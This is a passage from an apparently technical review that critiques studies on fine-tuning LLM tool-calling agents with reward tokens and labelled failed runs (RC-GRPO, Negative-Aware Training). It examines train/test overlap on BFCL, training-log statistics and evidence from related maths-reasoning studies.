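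Running SFT for five epochs would have tested the effect of the extra passes over the expert solutions. Mixing in the same 1,440 runs without labels, for the same number of updates, would have tested the effect of the reward tokens. The experiment included neither comparison, so its result could come from the failed runs, the reward tokens, the extra passes, the extra updates or some combination of these.

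Both Qwen agents then went through several hundred steps of GRPO, but the one that had started with SFT still finished 20 tasks behind the other. The longer, labelled Stage 1 therefore gave an advantage that GRPO didn't eliminate, though the cause is unclear.

LLaMA's smaller gain is hard to interpret for another reason. The failed runs all came from Qwen, so LLaMA learned from another model's mistakes, which may have been less useful than learning from its own. But LLaMA also did worse than Qwen after ordinary SFT and GRPO, so it may have been harder to train for these tasks.

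The comparison of GRPO with and without tokens also has problems. The hyperparameter tables list a batch size of 256 for GRPO with tokens and 64 for the baseline GRPO. If those settings applied to the agents in the results table, GRPO with tokens used four times as much data per update. The larger batch can't have been enough by itself to improve results, since GRPO with tokens did no better than plain GRPO after SFT, but it might still have helped an agent that started from a better Stage 1.

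It is also unclear which prompts the plain GRPO agent saw. Zhong and colleagues describe standard GRPO as sampling without a reward token, but every prompt in reward-conditioned fine-tuning had contained one. An agent that moved from that fine-tuning to plain GRPO would therefore have faced unfamiliar prompts. It might have done worse because it lost the high-reward token, not because its attempts lacked variety. Training an agent with the high-reward token in every GRPO prompt would have settled this, and is also the obvious thing to try if users will only ever use that token.

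### Test tasks with close relatives in the training set

BFCL has no official training set, as *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out, so developers who want to train on it have to split the tasks themselves. The split requires care because tasks with the same index number in the four categories share a goal and an environment, according to *Asking Earns Nothing*. An agent that has learned the reference solution to the base version of a task has already seen much of what it needs for the other three.

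Zhong and colleagues say that they kept tasks with the same number together, either all in training or all in testing. Their own counts rule this out:

| Category | Training tasks | Test tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 182 | 18 | 200 |
| Long context | 177 | 23 | 200 |
| Missing function | 183 | 17 | 200 |
| Missing parameter | 178 | 22 | 200 |

Each number occurs once in each category. If the split had kept the four versions of each number together, every number chosen for testing would have added one task to each category, so the 80 test tasks would have included 20 from each. The paper attributes the unequal counts to splitting by number first, but that procedure would have made the counts equal.

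The missing-function category has only 17 test tasks, so the test data can include at most 17 complete sets of four, or 68 tasks. At least 12 of the 80 test tasks must therefore have another version of the same scenario in the training set.

The true number is probably much higher. The counts look like the result of picking 80 of the 800 tasks at random, ignoring the shared numbers. Each category would then have 20 test tasks on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.7, and all four counts are within 3 of that average. With such a split, nearly every test task would have at least one sibling in training, and the average test task would have 2.7.

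The accuracy figures confirm that the agents were tested on these numbers of tasks. Each Qwen agent's category scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 18, 17, 22 or 23, and those numbers add up to its overall score. For the best LLaMA agent and one of the commercial models, some category scores fit only if the paper printed them in the wrong columns.

All the trained agents had access to the same sibling tasks, so the overlap doesn't automatically favour one of them. But it could give an advantage to agents trained for longer. With 2.7 siblings per test task, a model would be trained on a solution to the same scenario about 13 times over five epochs, compared with about five times over two. An agent that memorised solutions would score higher, and this would be mistaken for better tool calling.

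Results from models trained on other data suggest how much the overlap might matter. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) reports 11.5% on multi-turn BFCL for Qwen2.5-7B, almost the same as Zhong and colleagues' starting figure. Versions of the model fine-tuned on synthetic conversations scored between 22.6% and 24.5%. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), the model started at 13.1% and gained 3.7 points from reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks. Zhong and colleagues' weakest trained version of Qwen scored 46.25%, so training on BFCL's own tasks probably accounts for much of even the baseline results.

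This affects the comparison with commercial models most. Zhong and colleagues tested five of them on the same 80 tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 61.25%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored lowest, at 50%. Qwen scored 85%, and its lead over Opus 4.5 is too large to be due to chance. But Qwen had trained on the reference solutions and then practised on hundreds of related tasks in the same simulated systems. Zhong and colleagues gave the commercial models no such preparation. The comparison therefore shows that a small model can become good at a particular set of tools by training on them, but not that reward tokens made Qwen better at tool calling in general than models many times its size.

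The scores are also not comparable with the official leaderboard, because Zhong and colleagues merged the user's separate requests into one prompt with numbered steps. The official test presents the requests turn by turn, and an agent passes only if every turn is correct. In this turn-by-turn format, according to *Critical-State RL* (2026), the missing-function tasks require the agent to hold back a call while the tool is unavailable and make it after the next message announces that the tool is available. In the missing-parameter tasks, agents typically err by changing something before the user has supplied the missing value.

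A merged prompt would remove some of that difficulty. If step 3 leaves out a file name and step 4 provides it, the agent can read both steps before making any call. This might be why the best Qwen agent did better on missing-function tasks (15 of 17) than on base tasks (14 of 18), although the numbers are small.

Changes to the prompt can matter as much as training. Liu, Qian and colleagues raised the multi-turn score of another small model, Qwen3-4B, from 22.7% to 37.2% by adding a few instructions about multi-turn work to the system prompt. Reinforcement learning then raised it to only 39.4%. They also found that putting the whole conversation history into one user message, instead of the model's normal chat format, lowered the score by 6 to 8 points. Zhong and colleagues used this merged format throughout, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between their own agents much, but it means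 the 85% score comes from a modified test.

### Whether more varied rewards explain the gain

Zhong and colleagues' explanation for the benefit of tokens during GRPO rests on two propositions. The first concerns plain GRPO after SFT. Suppose that SFT has brought the model close to the expert, so that at each of T steps −log π(expert's action) is at most ε. Then the probability that all G runs in a group reproduce the expert trajectory is at least

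e^(−G × T × ε)

With five runs of five calls and ε = 0.01, at least 78% of groups would contain five identical successes, and these groups would give GRPO no learning signal.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to an agent that already solves its training tasks. GRPO can't improve such an agent further on those tasks. The agent may still fail new tasks, as the SFT agents did about half the time or more, but it isn't obvious that making it occasionally fail the training tasks would help. The proposition also doesn't apply if the agent reliably makes the same wrong call on a task, so that all five runs fail.

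The second proposition says that tokens guarantee some variation. If the average reward under the two tokens differs by at least Δ, the expected variance within a group satisfies

E[σ²] ≥ (G − 1)/G × p(1 − p) × Δ²

Here Δ is the token gap on the task. With five runs and p = 0.5, the bound is 0.2 × Δ². A gap of 100 points guarantees an expected variance of 0.2, the highest possible for five independent runs with pass-or-fail rewards. A gap of 32 points, as in the previous section's search example, guarantees only 0.02.

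*Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the variance of pass-or-fail rewards depends only on the success rate q and is proportional to q(1 − q). When the training program draws tokens at random, q is the average of the success rates under the two tokens. The low-reward token therefore changes the variance only by lowering the average success rate, and making the agent fail more often by any other means would have the same effect.

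Whether this helps depends on how difficult the task is. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time under the high-reward token and 10% of the time under the low-reward token. Using both equally often brings the average to 50% and raises the share of groups with mixed results from 41% to 94%. On a harder task, where the rates might be 10% and 0%, using both lowers the average to 5% and the share of mixed groups from 41% to 23%. If the low-reward token always leads to failure, using it increases the variance only on tasks where the agent already succeeds more than two thirds of the time under the high-reward token. The low-reward token therefore makes uniform groups more likely on the tasks the agent most needs to learn.

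A larger variance doesn't necessarily mean that the agent learns more, either. If every high-reward run on a task succeeds and every low-reward run fails, all the high-reward runs in a mixed group get the same positive advantage, whether they list the directory before moving the file or move it straight away. GRPO pushes up the probability of both kinds of run, but probabilities have to add up to 1, so the changes cancel out on average. The same happens with the low-reward runs, which all get the same negative advantage. The expected update from the rewards is therefore zero, even though the variance is as high as it can be.

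The agent can improve its behaviour under the high-reward token only if some high-reward runs do better than others. Plain GRPO with the high-reward token in every prompt could use all five runs for this comparison, while the random draw assigns the other token to about half of them. The variance in the second proposition comes from the difference between the tokens, and the agent can't learn which calls are better from that difference alone.

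The low-reward runs might help in another way, by teaching the agent to recover from a bad start. An agent that begins badly under the low-reward token and then recovers gets a reward of 1, and what it learns could carry over to the high-reward token because both tokens use the same weights. Zhong and colleagues don't test this.

Learning of that kind would also weaken the tokens' effect. In Stage 2 the reward is 1 for a completed task under either token, so GRPO trains the agent to succeed even when the prompt contains low_reward. Quark avoids this problem by scoring each new text and then choosing the token that matches the score, whereas RC-GRPO chooses the token first and never changes it to match the score. As the agent learns to succeed under both tokens, the token gap should shrink, and so should the guaranteed variance, which is proportional to the square of the gap. The KL term slows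 this down by keeping the agent close to its Stage 1 behaviour under each token, but it doesn't reward the agent for behaving differently under the two tokens.

### The training logs

Zhong and colleagues also used their training logs to argue that the tokens didn't work merely by making the agent more random. They measured entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Early values are averages over the first 70 training steps, and late values are averages over the last 70. The advantage spread is meant to be the difference between the highest and lowest advantage within a group. All the figures are for Qwen:

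| Training | Entropy, early to late | Correlation of entropy with reward | Late advantage spread | Late gradient size | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, plain GRPO | 0.037 to 0.216 | +0.06 | 3.22 | 6.5 | 48.75% |
| SFT, GRPO with tokens | 0.104 to 0.317 | +0.09 | 3.51 | 14.2 | 46.25% |
| Reward-conditioned fine-tuning, plain GRPO | 0.029 to 0.066 | +0.49 | 3.46 | 2.5 | 73.75% |
| Reward-conditioned fine-tuning, GRPO with tokens | 0.079 to 0.037 | −0.15 | 3.58 | 2.7 | 85.00% |

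The best agent's entropy fell during training and ended the lowest of the four, while the entropy of the other three rose. This is reasonable evidence that high randomness late in training didn't cause the best agent's success.

Early in training, though, the agents with tokens were more random, with almost three times the average entropy. Starting from the same Stage 1 model, GRPO with tokens began at 0.079, compared with 0.029 for plain GRPO. After SFT, the figures were 0.104 and 0.037. If exploration matters most at the beginning, the logs are compatible with the explanation that Zhong and colleagues wanted to exclude. The correlations don't help much, because entropy and reward both drift during a run, and two drifting quantities can correlate without either affecting the other.

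The logs also show no sign that learning had stopped after SFT. Late in training, the two SFT agents had larger gradients than the other two, and the agent with both SFT and tokens had the largest gradients and the lowest accuracy of the four. Large gradients can be mostly noise, so this doesn't prove that the SFT agents were learning well. But their poor results had been attributed to vanishing updates, and the updates hadn't vanished by the end.

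The reported advantage spreads are harder to accept. All four exceed 2.5, the largest spread possible within a group of five runs with rewards of 0 and 1, as the table of advantages above shows (+2.00 and −0.50, or +0.50 and −2.00).

The logged reward may not have been simply 0 or 1, for instance because the training program gave partial credit, but that alone wouldn't explain the reported spreads. For any five numbers, the difference between the highest and the lowest is at most √10, or about 3.16, times their standard deviation. Even the smallest reported spread, 3.22, is above this limit. Either the groups were larger than five or the logs recorded something else.

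The logs probably recorded the highest and lowest advantages in the whole batch, which would explain the highest reported value, 3.58 for the best agent. Many programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of values, here four instead of five. The largest possible advantage in a group of five is then 1.79 instead of 2.00, and the smallest is −1.79. One group can't contain both, since the largest requires one success and the smallest requires four, but a batch of many groups easily can, and the difference between them is exactly 3.58.

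If so, the spread is a poor measure of how much variety there was within a typical group. One group with one success and another with four successes are enough to produce the maximum, even if every other group in the batch is uniform. Larger batches are more likely to contain both. The listed batch size was 256 for GRPO with tokens and 64 for plain GRPO, and the two agents trained with tokens had the two highest spreads. Batch size could therefore explain the difference that Zhong and colleagues offer as support for their variance argument.

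## Experiments that label failed agent runs in plain words

Wang and colleagues trained on the same mix of successful and failed runs with and without labels, a comparison that Zhong and colleagues left out. They call the labelled version Negative-Aware Training (NAT), and it uses an ordinary sentence as the reward token. In their main test, adding the failed runs without labels produced about four fifths of the improvement, and adding the labels produced the rest.

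### How Negative-Aware Training works

Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 attempt about 7,000 maths questions from GSM8K three times each, with a different amount of randomness each time. At every step, GPT-3.5 wrote a "thought", a short piece of reasoning about what to do next, and then an action that either sent an expression to a calculator or submitted a final answer. About 9,000 runs ended in a correct answer and about 12,000 failed. For question answering, a web search tool replaced the calculator.

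They then added a sentence to each question: "Please generate a solution that correctly answers the question" if the run had succeeded, or the same sentence with "incorrectly" in place of "correctly" if it had failed. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, a small open model from 2023, on both kinds of run and always asked it for a correct solution at test time.

In the unlabelled version, a neutral request for a solution followed every question. The runs and the amount of training were the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the label.

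### How much the label adds

The maths score is the average accuracy on GSM8K and three other sets of word problems. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), makes the same comparison with two model sizes and two numbers of successes, always adding 10,000 failures. The two versions used different training settings, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

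| Model and version | Successes only | Unlabelled mixing | NAT | Change from adding failures | Change from adding labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2025 version | 50.98 | 54.85 | 55.87 | +3.87 | +1.02 |
| 7B, 2,000 successes, 2024 | 55.90 | 63.39 | 64.64 | +7.49 | +1.25 |
| 7B, 5,000 successes, 2024 | 64.17 | 64.95 | 67.42 | +0.78 | +2.47 |
| 13B, 2,000 successes, 2024 | 65.18 | 66.53 | 67.74 | +1.35 | +1.21 |
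| 13B, 5,000 successes, 2024 | 70.76 | 69.10 | 71.28 | −1.66 | +2.18 |

The four-fifths figure comes from the first row and doesn't hold in general. The effect of the failures ranged from a gain of 7.5 points to a loss of 1.7, while the label always added between 1 and 2.5 points, and added most when there were 5,000 successes. An agent with that many good examples has less to learn from failures but can still pick up their mistakes, so it makes sense that telling successes from failures would matter more.

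The four test sets contain 4,938 questions in total. If we treat the agents as having answered separate questions, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two averages is about ±2 points. Only the two label gains with 5,000 successes exceed that margin, although all five are in the same direction. The margin doesn't include variation between training runs, which could be just as large.

The effect of the failures is harder to isolate, because adding them also lengthened the training. In the 2024 experiments, 2,000 successes gave about 62 weight updates, and adding 10,000 failures raised this to 375. Wang and colleagues don't report a successes-only agent trained for 375 updates. But extra updates alone can't be enough to raise the score, since adding 10,000 failures from a weaker model lowered it by 3 points with just as much training.

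Wang and colleagues also compared NAT with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, and DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. PPO scored 51.11 on maths and DPO 49.64, about the same as training on successes alone. These are weak baselines. Wang and colleagues describe the resources for exploration on question answering as very limited, and a PPO run with more resources might have done much better.

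### Question answering

The pattern was similar when the agent had a search engine. On HotpotQA, exact match counts answers identical to the reference, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words. These are the 7B results from the 2025 version:

| Training | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, F1 | StrategyQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 27.80 | 36.45 | 55.40 |
| DPO | 26.40 | 34.83 | – |
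| PPO | 28.20 | 36.47 | 60.00 |
| Unlabelled mixing | 28.80 | 40.59 | 62.40 |
| NAT | 29.60 | 42.50 | 65.80 |

The label accounts for roughly a third of the gain in F1 and in StrategyQA accuracy. The scores are all consistent with test sets of 500 questions, which would make the margin of error on StrategyQA about 6 points. The gain from failed runs is just outside this margin, while the label's 3.4 points are well within it. The 2024 version averages five runs on HotpotQA, where the label raised exact match by 0.76 points for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 13B model. The 13B model's F1 did not improve.

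The StrategyQA results are the better evidence that agents can learn from failed runs, because the 2024 experiment added only 500 of them to 1,000 successful runs, making training 50% longer. The agent trained only on successes barely beat random guessing. Because the successful runs include lucky guesses, a failed StrategyQA run may be almost as useful an example as a successful one.

### Whether the wording matters

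The 2024 version also tries other labels:

| Label on successes | Label on failures | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| A random string | Another random string | 64.04 |
| Good | Bad | 63.91 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 63.55 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 63.33 |
| A | B | 63.15 |

In the most informative row, "correct" and "incorrect" were swapped. The agent learned to produce its better solutions when the prompt contained "incorrect", and it did about as well as with the normal labels. Fine-tuning had evidently overridden the word's earlier effect on the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label helps simply because it distinguishes the two kinds of run. If so, a special token such as high_reward should work as well as a sentence.

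The same table gives a reason to doubt how much the label helped. The scores suggest this test used the 7B model with 2,000 successes, for which unlabelled mixing scored 63.39. Two of the five labels scored lower, and the average of all five was only 0.2 points higher. The standard wording scored 64.64 in the main comparison but 63.55 here, a difference almost as large as the gain attributed to the label.

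The first version of the paper describes NAT as implicit contrastive learning, but nothing in the loss compares a success with a failure.

### Newer models and more tools

Wang and colleagues also trained four other models, but without an unlabelled version, so these results can't separate the effect of adding failures from the effect of labelling them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained the most, rising from 42.55 with successes alone to 59.70 with NAT. Part of this gain may only make up for harm done by training on successes alone, after which the model solved just 18% of GSM8K, fewer than the older LLaMA-2 7B did after the same training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started much higher and rose only from 77.86 to 79.82, and NAT made it slightly worse on one of the four test sets.

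Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, moving from simple tools such as a calculator and a search engine to ToolBench, whose tasks involve a large collection of online services. GPT-4 judged which training runs had succeeded. The average pass rate rose from 34.13% to 37.27%, with improvements in four of the six task groups and declines in two. Most of the gain came from the group that combines tools from different collections, where the rate rose from 24.59% to 39.89%. Without that group, the average gain would have been less than one percentage point.

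### Better reasoning and worse calls

To see what the agents had learned, Wang and colleagues examined their runs on the GSM8K test questions. The agents were the 7B models trained on 2,000 successes, with or without failures:

| Training | Accuracy | Tool-call errors | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 35.63% | 3.58% | 3.12 |
| Unlabelled mixing | 44.43% | 10.47% | 3.92 |
| NAT | 46.93% | 7.90% | 3.71 |

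Adding failed runs to the training data made the agents better at maths but worse at using the calculator. Wang and colleagues infer that the failures improved the agents' thoughts, meaning their reasoning and planning, enough to outweigh the calculator errors. They didn't grade the thoughts separately, but better calculator use can't explain the higher accuracy. The agents also took more turns, so they may have learned to split problems into smaller steps.

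One example from the paper shows how the agents differed. They had to find the weight of a 200-foot redwood whose 10-foot sections each weighed 400 pounds before termites ate 30% of the wood. The agent trained on successes made a valid calculator call but multiplied by 10 where it should have divided, and answered 560,000 pounds. The agent trained without labels entered "30% of 400 pounds per foot" into the calculator, which returned a syntax error. The NAT agent worked out that a damaged section weighs 280 pounds, multiplied by 20 sections and correctly answered 5,600 pounds.

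The label only partly separated the successful runs from the failed ones. In the training data, 4.01% of calls in the successes were faulty, compared with 15.33% in the full mixture. Training on the failures as well raised the agent's own error rate, and the label removed a little over a third of that increase. If the agent had followed the label perfectly, its error rate should have stayed close to that of the successes-only agent. It was still imitating some of the failures when asked for a correct solution, which is also how it could have benefited from their reasoning. Perfect separation would have removed both the extra errors and any benefit from that reasoning.

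A second test used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that comes next. Wang and colleagues trained models on 500 successful runs plus up to 12,000 failed ones, then measured their perplexity on 100 other successful runs. Perplexity fell as they added failures, but levelled off well above that of a model trained on 2,500 successes. Failures therefore taught the model some of what more successes would have, but even 12,000 of them did not make up for the missing successes.

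It isn't clear how much of that shared knowledge is reasoning. GPT-3.5 wrote both the successful and failed runs, so a model could get better at predicting the held-out runs just by learning GPT-3.5's style and the format of its tool calls.

### Wrong reasoning without tools

Studies of written reasoning give similar results. When Wang and colleagues tested models without a calculator, training on successes alone scored 52.69, mixing in unlabelled failures scored 58.45, and NAT scored 59.37. This test used fewer failures than successes, and the label again added little, accounting for 0.92 points of the 6.68-point gain.

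Tong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, fine-tuned two sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model, on correct and incorrect solutions, with a marker for "correct rationale" or "incorrect rationale" before each one. The correct solutions came from existing datasets and the incorrect ones from Google's PaLM 2. Accuracy was higher than with fine-tuning on only the correct solutions in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 6.2 points. On GSM8K, the smaller model rose from 14.28% to 18.36%, and the larger one only from 23.81% to 24.29%.

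These results agree with NAT's finding that failures can help, but they don show whether the markers helped, because Tong and colleagues didn't train on the same mixture without them. The marker also identified each solution's author, as the reward token did in Zhong and colleagues' data.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, dropped the labels altogether. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to maths problems, then fine-tuned five models on correct solutions only, wrong solutions only or a mixture. They tested the models on maths and on general reasoning, which the training hadn't covered:

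| Model | Maths: correct / wrong / mixed | General reasoning: correct / wrong / mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.60 / 37.20 / 36.29 | 41.50 / 52.39 / 51.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.51 / 53.48 / 52.66 | 51.44 / 66.19 / 65.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.24 / 63.75 / 67.35 | 65.85 / 75.81 / 76.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.01 / 74.08 / 71.74 | 71.31 / 81.17 / 80.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.67 / 20.49 / 22.22 | 36.72 / 51.07 / 51.49 |

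Whether the solutions were right made little consistent difference to maths scores. On general reasoning, models trained on wrong solutions scored 10 to 15 points higher than models trained on correct ones, and models trained on the mixture did about as well as those trained on wrong solutions alone. When the training questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the models were tested on maths, those trained on wrong solutions scored an average of only 2 points higher than those trained on correct ones.

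Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit to the variety of wrong solutions, which fail in many ways but still contain valid steps. Correct solutions follow similar patterns that a model can quickly memorise. Models trained on the wrong solutions made less certain predictions of each next word and wrote "wait" and "maybe" more often.

There are other possible explanations. Unless every question supplied both a right and a wrong solution, the wrong ones would tend to come from harder questions. When Tian and colleagues had another model classify the errors in the maths solutions, it put 71% of them in a category called "evaluation system". The name suggests that the marking was often at fault. If so, many of the "wrong" solutions may have been sound. For Llama, training on wrong solutions looked better partly because it did less damage. Its MMLU score fell from 66.49 to 62.14 after training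 on wrong maths solutions, compared with 41.95 after training on correct ones.

Still, *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on a stronger model's reasoning sometimes beat training on human-written solutions, even though all of the model's solutions ended in a wrong answer. Paraphrasing the human solutions to sound more like the model being trained also improved results. This supports the idea that a failed run can be useful partly because of how it is written.

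Tian and colleagues say that earlier work with labels doesn't establish whether raw failures help a model generalise. But NAT's unlabelled version did train on raw failures, and it improved on three maths sets outside its training data, though these were much closer to the training questions than MMLU is to maths. The larger difference is that Tian and colleagues' models had no tools, so their results don't cover the main harm Wang and colleagues found, which was that models learned to make faulty tool calls.

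### When unlabelled failures hurt

*AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that including failed runs in the training data made agents worse. The runs came mostly from GPT-4 and covered six kinds of task, including online shopping, databases and household chores in a text simulation. A 7B Llama 2 model trained with the failures filtered out scored 1.96 on those kinds of task and 0.65 on new ones, on a scale that weights tasks by difficulty. It scored 1.34 and 0.47 when trained on the unfiltered runs.

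Wang and colleagues attributed the result of this earlier study, by Zeng and colleagues, to the quantity and quality of its failures. Zeng and colleagues kept 1,866 runs from 35,341 instructions, so if each instruction produced one run, there were about 18 failures for every success. But two thirds of the instructions came from a single web-browsing dataset. Without it, there were about 6 failures for every success, close to the 5 to 1 ratio in NAT's most successful experiment, so quality seems the more likely explanation. The failures in Zeng and colleagues' study could include runs in which the agent repeated the same output until the system stopped it, which are poor examples of reasoning or tool use.

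More recent agent studies have also had conflicting results with unlabelled failures. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 12.4% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on all 264,207 runs, and 5.06% after training on only the 83,448 successful ones. The unfiltered set was three times as large, which could explain much of the difference.

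*Terminal-World* (2026) controls for the amount of training data on the same benchmark. An 8B model scored 15.7% when trained on all 5,700 runs, 12.4% when trained on a mix of 2,300 successful and failed runs, and 10.1% when trained on 2,300 successful runs. It solved about two more of the 89 tasks with the mix than with the same number of successes. The difference was the same for a 14B model, and it is too small to rule out chance.

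Coding agents benefited less. *SERA* (2026) found that checking whether the training runs were correct made little difference to performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes. In *Dockerless* (2026), training on 16,000 unfiltered runs did not improve the original model, but training on the 4,000 runs that a verifier ranked highest did. The original model already solved about 59% of SWE-bench Verified, so it probably had little to learn from the ordinary steps in a failed run. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) likewise favours strict filtering for agents that do machine-learning research.

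None of these agent studies labelled the failures. Unlabelled failures hurt in only one of the NAT maths comparisons, the 13B model with 5,000 successes. Adding them there lowered the score by 1.7 points, while adding labelled failures raised it by 0.5.

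## How many failures, of what kind, and how they are marked

A developer who keeps failed runs must also choose how many to use, which ones, and how to label them. Wang and colleagues tested some of these choices on agents, but Zhong and colleagues tested none, so much of the remaining evidence comes from models that solve maths problems without tools.

### How many failures

Wang and colleagues held the number of successful maths runs at 2,000 or 5,000 and added as many as 12,000 failed ones. In both cases, scores rose and then levelled off at about 11,000 failures, with a larger gain for 2,000 successes. They also fixed the failures at 10,000 and reduced the successes from 5,000 to 500, and the failures helped more as successes became scarcer.

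The plateau shows only in the last few points of the curve, because there were no more failures to add. It began at the same number of failures in both cases, although the ratio of failures to successes was 5.5 to 1 in one and 2.2 to 1 in the other. The curve may have flattened because later failures added nothing new. All the failures came from repeated attempts at the same questions, so later ones would often repeat earlier mistakes.

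In question answering with a search engine, adding failures to 2,000 successful HotpotQA runs lowered the score. With 500 successes, adding 500 failures helped, but the score began to fall at 1,000. A ratio of 2 failures to 1 success was therefore too high for HotpotQA, while 20 to 1 still helped in maths, so a developer can't safely copy a ratio from one kind of task to another.

Zhong and colleagues call their even split essential for learning reward-conditioned generation, but they tried no other ratio.

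The ratio of failures to successes does not change the ideal high-reward policy, but it does change how much of a real model's training is on successes. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 375 updates of 64 runs each, or 24,000 runs in total. With 2,000 successes alone, the model trains on each success 12 times. With 10,000 failures added, it trains on each success only twice, and an average batch contains about 11 successes and 53 failures. Most of the training is then on behaviour that no user will ask for. Wang and colleagues kept the number of passes over the data fixed, so adding failures made training longer but did not reduce how often the model trained on each success.

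A weight on the failures would separate their number from their influence:

loss = −Σ(successes) log π(a | h, high) − λ Σ(failures) log π(a | h, low)

With 2,000 successes and 10,000 failures, λ = 0.2 gives the two groups equal weight without discarding anything. Neither agent study tried this.

The ratio does affect the ideal policy if the developer uses guidance, which compares the model's behaviour with and without the label. In the earlier search example, plain conditioning gives the better call a 63% share whether the developer keeps all the failures or only a tenth of them. Guidance with w = 3 raises that share to 96% with all the failures, but only to 76% with a tenth of them, because the unlabelled data then looks more like the successes.

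The most careful test of proportions comes from maths reasoning. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a loss that moves the probability of each solution towards a target based on its reward. A failure can therefore directly make similar solutions less likely, which doesn't happen in reward-conditioned fine-tuning. They varied the example solutions for each problem, all written by a stronger model:

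| Successes per problem | Failures per problem | Average accuracy on four maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 43.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 44.56 |
| 1 | 2 | 43.19 |
| 0 | 3 | 42.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 43.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 44.11 |

Adding a failure to two successes raised the score by 1.40 points, while adding a third success raised it by 0.30. Adding a second failure then lowered it by 0.45. But these examples were a small part of the training data, which also included up to 40 of the model's own attempts at each problem, many of them wrong. In some rows, the true share of failures was therefore much higher than the table suggests, so the table doesn't show what proportion to use.

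The reported precision is also hard to believe. Cheng and colleagues give their main method's accuracy on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, as 20.67 ± 0.06 over five training runs. With 32 answers per problem, each of the five models must have got either 198 or 199 of 960 answers right. Random sampling should have produced more variation than that, even from a single model. The table's figures come from one run per row, so differences of about a point are at best weak evidence.

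Two studies of reasoning compare unlabelled wrong solutions with an equal number of correct ones. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a 14B model trained on 19,000 wrong solutions scored 41.67 and 34.00 on two maths tests, while the same model trained instead on 19,000 correct solutions to the same problems scored 52.75 and 39.42. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) replaced the wrong solutions in a mixed training set with the same number of additional correct ones, and the average score on general reasoning barely changed, from 43.7 to 43.4. Correct solutions seem to be more useful than wrong ones when the training set has only one kind, but the advantage may disappear once the set already has plenty of correct ones.

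### Which failures

The choice of failures can matter more than their number. Wang and colleagues took 10,000 failures either from GPT-3.5, which had also produced the successes, or from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B. These are the average maths scores:

| Successes | No failures | With GPT-3.5 failures | With LLaMA failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55.90 | 64.64 (+8.74) | 52.74 (−3.16) |
| 5,000 | 64.17 | 67.42 (+3.25) | 57.97 (−6.20) |

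All the failures carried the "incorrect" label, so the drops in performance show that the low-reward behaviour still affected the high-reward behaviour. The drop was larger with 5,000 successes, perhaps because the better agent had more performance to lose.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, but the failures also differed in other ways. GPT-3.5 fails mainly on harder questions, while a weaker model also fails on easy ones. The LLaMA failures also came from a different model than the successes, so the label indicated which model produced a run as well as whether it succeeded. The score fell even though this might be expected to make the two kinds of run easier to distinguish. The result doesn't establish that an agent's own failures are always harmful. Zhong and colleagues used failures from the model they were training, and their agent improved, though they didn't isolate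 the effect of the failures.

Several studies outside tool use find that mistakes are more useful when they are nearly right. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, they subtracted the second copy's log-probability for each option from the first's and chose the option with the highest result, a method similar to guidance with a negative prompt. Accuracy was 60% before training, 66% with correct answers alone and 81% with both.

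The 81% came from training on wrong options for the same questions. Wrong answers taken from other science questions helped less. Even unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, so part of the gain came from the comparison itself. Multiple-choice tests may also favour this method, because the second copy can learn how test writers phrase wrong options. Agents write their own tool calls instead of choosing from a list of options.

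Cheng and colleagues compared types of failure directly. They kept two correct solutions per problem and added one wrong solution of a given type:

| Added failure | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | 66.69% |
| No readable final answer | 43.19 | 66.59% |
| Readable but wrong answer | 44.80 | 68.91% |
| Clearly invalid reasoning | 42.64 | 62.66% |
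| Mostly valid reasoning with a local error | 45.18 | 70.61% |

The nearly correct solutions outperformed the clearly invalid ones on all four tests. The doubts about precision apply here too, but the direction matches Hamdan and Yuret's result.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions, then used them as the worse answers in DPO. For three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, these solutions raised the average score by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, while ordinary wrong solutions lowered it by 0.5 to 3.9. The main advantage of the convincing solutions was therefore that they avoided this loss. Fine-tuning directly on unlabelled failures lowered the average score by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

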